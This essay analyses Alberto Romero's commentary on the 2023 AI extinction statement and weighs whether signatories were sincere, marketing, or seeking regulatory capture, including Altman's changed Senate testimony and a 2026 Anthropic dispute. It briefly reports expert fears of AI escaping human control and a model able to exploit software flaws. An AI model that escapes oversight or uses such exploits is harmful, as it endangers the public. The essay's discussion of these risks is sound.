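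Romero's view changed most clearly in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that it would hold back Claude Mythos Preview from public release. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026), Romero called it a "nuke for code", though defenders could also use it to find and repair the flaws. He wrote that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 from "caution born out of ignorance", whereas Anthropic seemed to know exactly what Mythos could do.

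The knowledge Romero had found missing in 2023 now seemed to be there, so he made the comparison he had doubted then. This fits awkwardly with the list from the previous August, where he had written that not even the best researchers could be certain what their models can do. The comparison is also narrower, because he was writing about a hacking tool used by people, which is closer to the danger Nielsen describes than to a machine that wipes out humanity by itself. As in 2023, he added that he was not taking sides. Eight days later, in *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore* (2026), he worried about who would be shut out and announced that "the non-democratic era of AI has started".

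## What Romero said about motives and signatories

In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero wrote that the signatories of the extinction statement sincerely saw themselves as successors to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, though he doubted that AI researchers knew enough about AGI to make that comparison. In his account, they felt a duty to speak up because they thought they were close to building something that could kill people everywhere. He asked whether this was a question "of self-responsibility or of self-importance" but did not answer.

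Romero offers this as a belief and cites no evidence for it, such as an interview with a signatory or a private remark. The only support in the item is Hendrycks's comparison with the atomic scientists. Hendrycks made that comparison while promoting the statement, so it shows how he wanted the public to see the signatories, which may not be how they saw themselves.

Both possibilities in Romero's question could be true, since a researcher can warn out of duty and also enjoy the role. Someone who overrates their own importance will probably feel the duty more strongly. Both possibilities also depend on the signatories having meant what they signed, which several of the people he quoted or could have quoted did not accept.

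Romero's explanation fits some signatories much better than others. Hinton, who helped invent the technology and then left Google, behaved roughly as a repentant atomic scientist would. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also helped build the technology they warned about, but they kept building it. The pandemic experts and the former president of Estonia had not built AI at all. Romero may have been thinking only of the five people he named, all AI researchers or heads of labs.

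### The twelve reactions

Romero reproduced 12 reactions from 14 people before giving his own view. None of them contains his theory about the Manhattan Project, and only one directly questions whether the signatories were sincere.

The most common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already causes. Emily Bender, a linguist, wanted people to worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Deb Raji was puzzled that people wanted to save the world when they could help the next person. A researcher who posts as Hardmaru wrote that authoritarian governments were using machine learning to control their populations while everyone else worried about runaway AGI. Gary Marcus agreed that reducing AI risk should be a top priority, but called extinction just one risk among many and not yet well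 understood.

These arguments are about priorities, so they can hold even if the risk of extinction is real. The Center for AI Safety had tried to answer them in advance by saying that societies can manage several risks at once and should take a "yes/and" approach. That is true, but the statement people signed ranked only one AI risk, extinction, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Yann LeCun and François Chollet saw no such system in sight. LeCun added that AI, unlike nuclear weapons and deadly pathogens, is good in itself because it amplifies human intelligence. He also promised that researchers would find ways to make human-level AI safe once they had a blueprint for it, but he gave no reason to expect that they would do so in time.

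The technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that nobody was making Google and OpenAI build something that might wipe out humanity, so they could stop that day if they honestly believed in the threat. "They do not, so they won't," he said. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa mocked the same inconsistency, paraphrasing the signatories as saying that AI could kill everyone and proposing to keep making it while trying to lower the odds.

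Merchant's inference is too hasty. People can believe something is deadly and keep doing it, as many smokers do. A lab director who expects rivals to carry on may also see no point in stopping alone. That reasoning is convenient, and the labs also have a financial motive to continue, but neither fact shows that the director disbelieves the warning.

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan thought that the greatest danger came from people who use technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to do that. This objection holds even if all those leaders are sincere.

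Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, made the most practical complaint. She told anyone worried about extinction that one way to cause it is to let language models act in the real world, for instance through plugins, which connect a chatbot to other services. OpenAI had started offering plugins in March 2023.

Romero called the reactions "mostly contrarian", but at least two of the people he quoted were not opponents. Ian Goodfellow had signed the statement, so his worry that machine learning was spreading faster than it was becoming reliable seems to be a reason for signing. Ryan Calo, a law professor, thought AI would threaten humanity by worsening inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources, and said he agreed with the statement to that extent. Romero himself believed the signatories were sincere, which contradicts Merchant's view.

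### Marketing, distraction and regulatory capture

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recalled a March column in which Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position, because a product that could end the world must be powerful enough to be worth buying. According to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), he also pointed out that OpenAI stood to profit from a fear-driven rush of business contracts. An essay in Undark extended the charge to scientists, who can use talk of extinction to persuade the public that their work is important. This is close to what Romero calls "self-importance", except that he thinks the scientists believe what they are saying.

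The same essay suggested that campaigning against extinction would lead to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, which would cost very little compared with repairing the damage AI was already doing to jobs, equality and the environment. Émile Torres, a philosopher whom Salon quoted, predicted that the signatories would never sign a similar document about the harm that companies like OpenAI were causing.

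Others suspected regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it. The comparison shows that the tactic exists but doesn't establish that anyone was using it here.

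The simplest explanation is that the signatories thought the risk was real. Romero's theory includes this but adds a claim about how they saw themselves, which is the part that most needs evidence.

A frightened researcher and a salesman might publish the same sentence, so the wording can't show which motive lies behind it. Their behaviour once the warning hurts their own interests is more informative. A salesman should drop the warning once it scares off customers or investors. An executive who hopes to capture the regulators should favour rules that burden rivals and resist rules that bind their own company. Someone trying to distract the public from present harms should avoid supporting measures against them. A sincere person should say much the same in private, should have said it before there was anything to sell, and should be willing to lose money over it. These tests are imperfect,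 because sincere people also keep quiet when speaking could harm them.

### What signatories said about themselves

The best direct evidence from 2023 concerns the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories asking why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

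These signatories wanted to get the attention of different groups. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, without whom he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the public noticed the risks, even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, one of the few whose main fear was existential risk, would do a lot to persuade a single person to take it more seriously.

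All this supports the part of Romero's explanation about a duty to warn, but gives little support to the part about creating something deadly for humanity. The interviewees talked about phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, lonely people growing attached to chatbots, and lost jobs. Distraction is also an unlikely motive for this group, since they were using a letter famous for warning about loss of control to draw attention to present harms. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did raise something like self-importance, but he saw it in the developers. He doubted that people with a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

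The sample is small, and about three quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute. The interviewees also approved how the paper presents them, so the paper was unlikely to reveal vanity or greed. The pause letter and the extinction statement were also separate documents with different lists of signatories.

Bengio signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he had signed the pause letter to alert the public, and that he probably would not have done so a year earlier, before progress sped up unexpectedly. He admitted there was little hope of slowing the companies but thought a discussion was worth starting. At that point he considered misuse by people the likely danger and said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. The letter also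 asked for watermarks and legal liability, so his signature counts against Torres's prediction, at least for academics. The heads of the leading labs had not signed it.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the extinction statement and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk worth taking seriously without panic, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". Neither Romero's explanation nor plain belief in the risk fits Schneier, who misjudged how others would read the statement. No commercial motive is needed to explain why he signed.

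Schneier also agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's guess that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If that guess was right, most signatories did not think they were about to create anything deadly. But the three had not surveyed the signatories either.

### Altman's change of position

Of the signatories, Altman's conduct best fits the suspicious explanations. He testified to a Senate committee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted companies to test such models internally and externally before release and to publish the results.

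Licences are a classic tool of regulatory capture because established companies can afford the paperwork and newcomers may not be able to. Small developers could not train models powerful enough to meet this licence's threshold, so the burden would have fallen first on OpenAI and its largest rivals, though it would also have made it harder for anyone to join them. Robert Bateman, a technology writer, gave a better reason for suspicion. Salon quoted his complaint that Altman had recently talked of leaving the European market over a proposal to make companies disclose their training data. Altman was not risking much by welcoming a hypothetical American licence while objecting to a European rule already in preparation.

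Altman returned to the Senate two years later. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, records that on 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Cruz's question was loaded, but a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman's reply conflicts with his earlier support for licensing. His answer was about data, infrastructure and keeping American products popular abroad. Cruz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned how the world works.

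Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, wrote that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 but that it was notably absent from his 2025 testimony. The later hearing was about competition with China, which accounts for some of the difference. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood.

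Wildeford's guess explains the change better than a fixed plan to capture regulators. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by 2025, so OpenAI had a larger position to protect and, if the capture theory were right, more reason to want licences. Altman may have believed his warning in 2023 and later changed his mind, or he may have stopped mentioning a worry that had become inconvenient. Either way, his record is not evidence of why Hinton or Bengio signed.

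### The dispute of September 2026

The argument over sincerity resumed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

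Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also thought the fantasy of extinction distracted from the damage AI was already doing. Critics had made both charges in 2023.

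This time there was more evidence to test them against. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still worked there, but Fortune (2026) reported him saying that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, an admission rarely found in advertising. *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, in The Information, reported that his warning might complicate the share sale. Axios noted that Hinton, who had left the industry, had given odds of 10 to 20 per cent.

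Some of the other evidence is harder to interpret. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. They probably know more, but they may also own more shares. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon. He was joining OpenAI's safety effort at the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described a warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus. Companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either fear or salesmanship.

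In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argued that the risks can be real while the warnings help to sell the technology, whether or not the people giving them intend it. This is more plausible than Seymour's version, but it is nearly impossible to refute, since any warning about a powerful product advertises its power.

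Knowing a speaker's motive does little to establish whether a claim is true. An electrician who says the wiring is dangerous may want the job and still be right. Motives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, and Hubinger had given a personal estimate that nobody could check. If researchers know as little about AGI as Romero suspected, even an honest estimate could be badly wrong.

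It is easier to check what people ask for than what they feel. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised Amodei for wanting transparency laws first and binding rules later, even though he said the danger might arrive before legislators had finished. Whether he was insincere or just cautious about what Congress would pass, the policy was too slow for the threat he described.

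The campaigners at the Center for AI Safety, which collected Amodei's signature in 2023, did not warn about extinction to help his company, Anthropic, sell shares. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published on 18 November ahead of the share sale, announced that it had joined a coalition accusing Anthropic of branding itself as safe while recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself.
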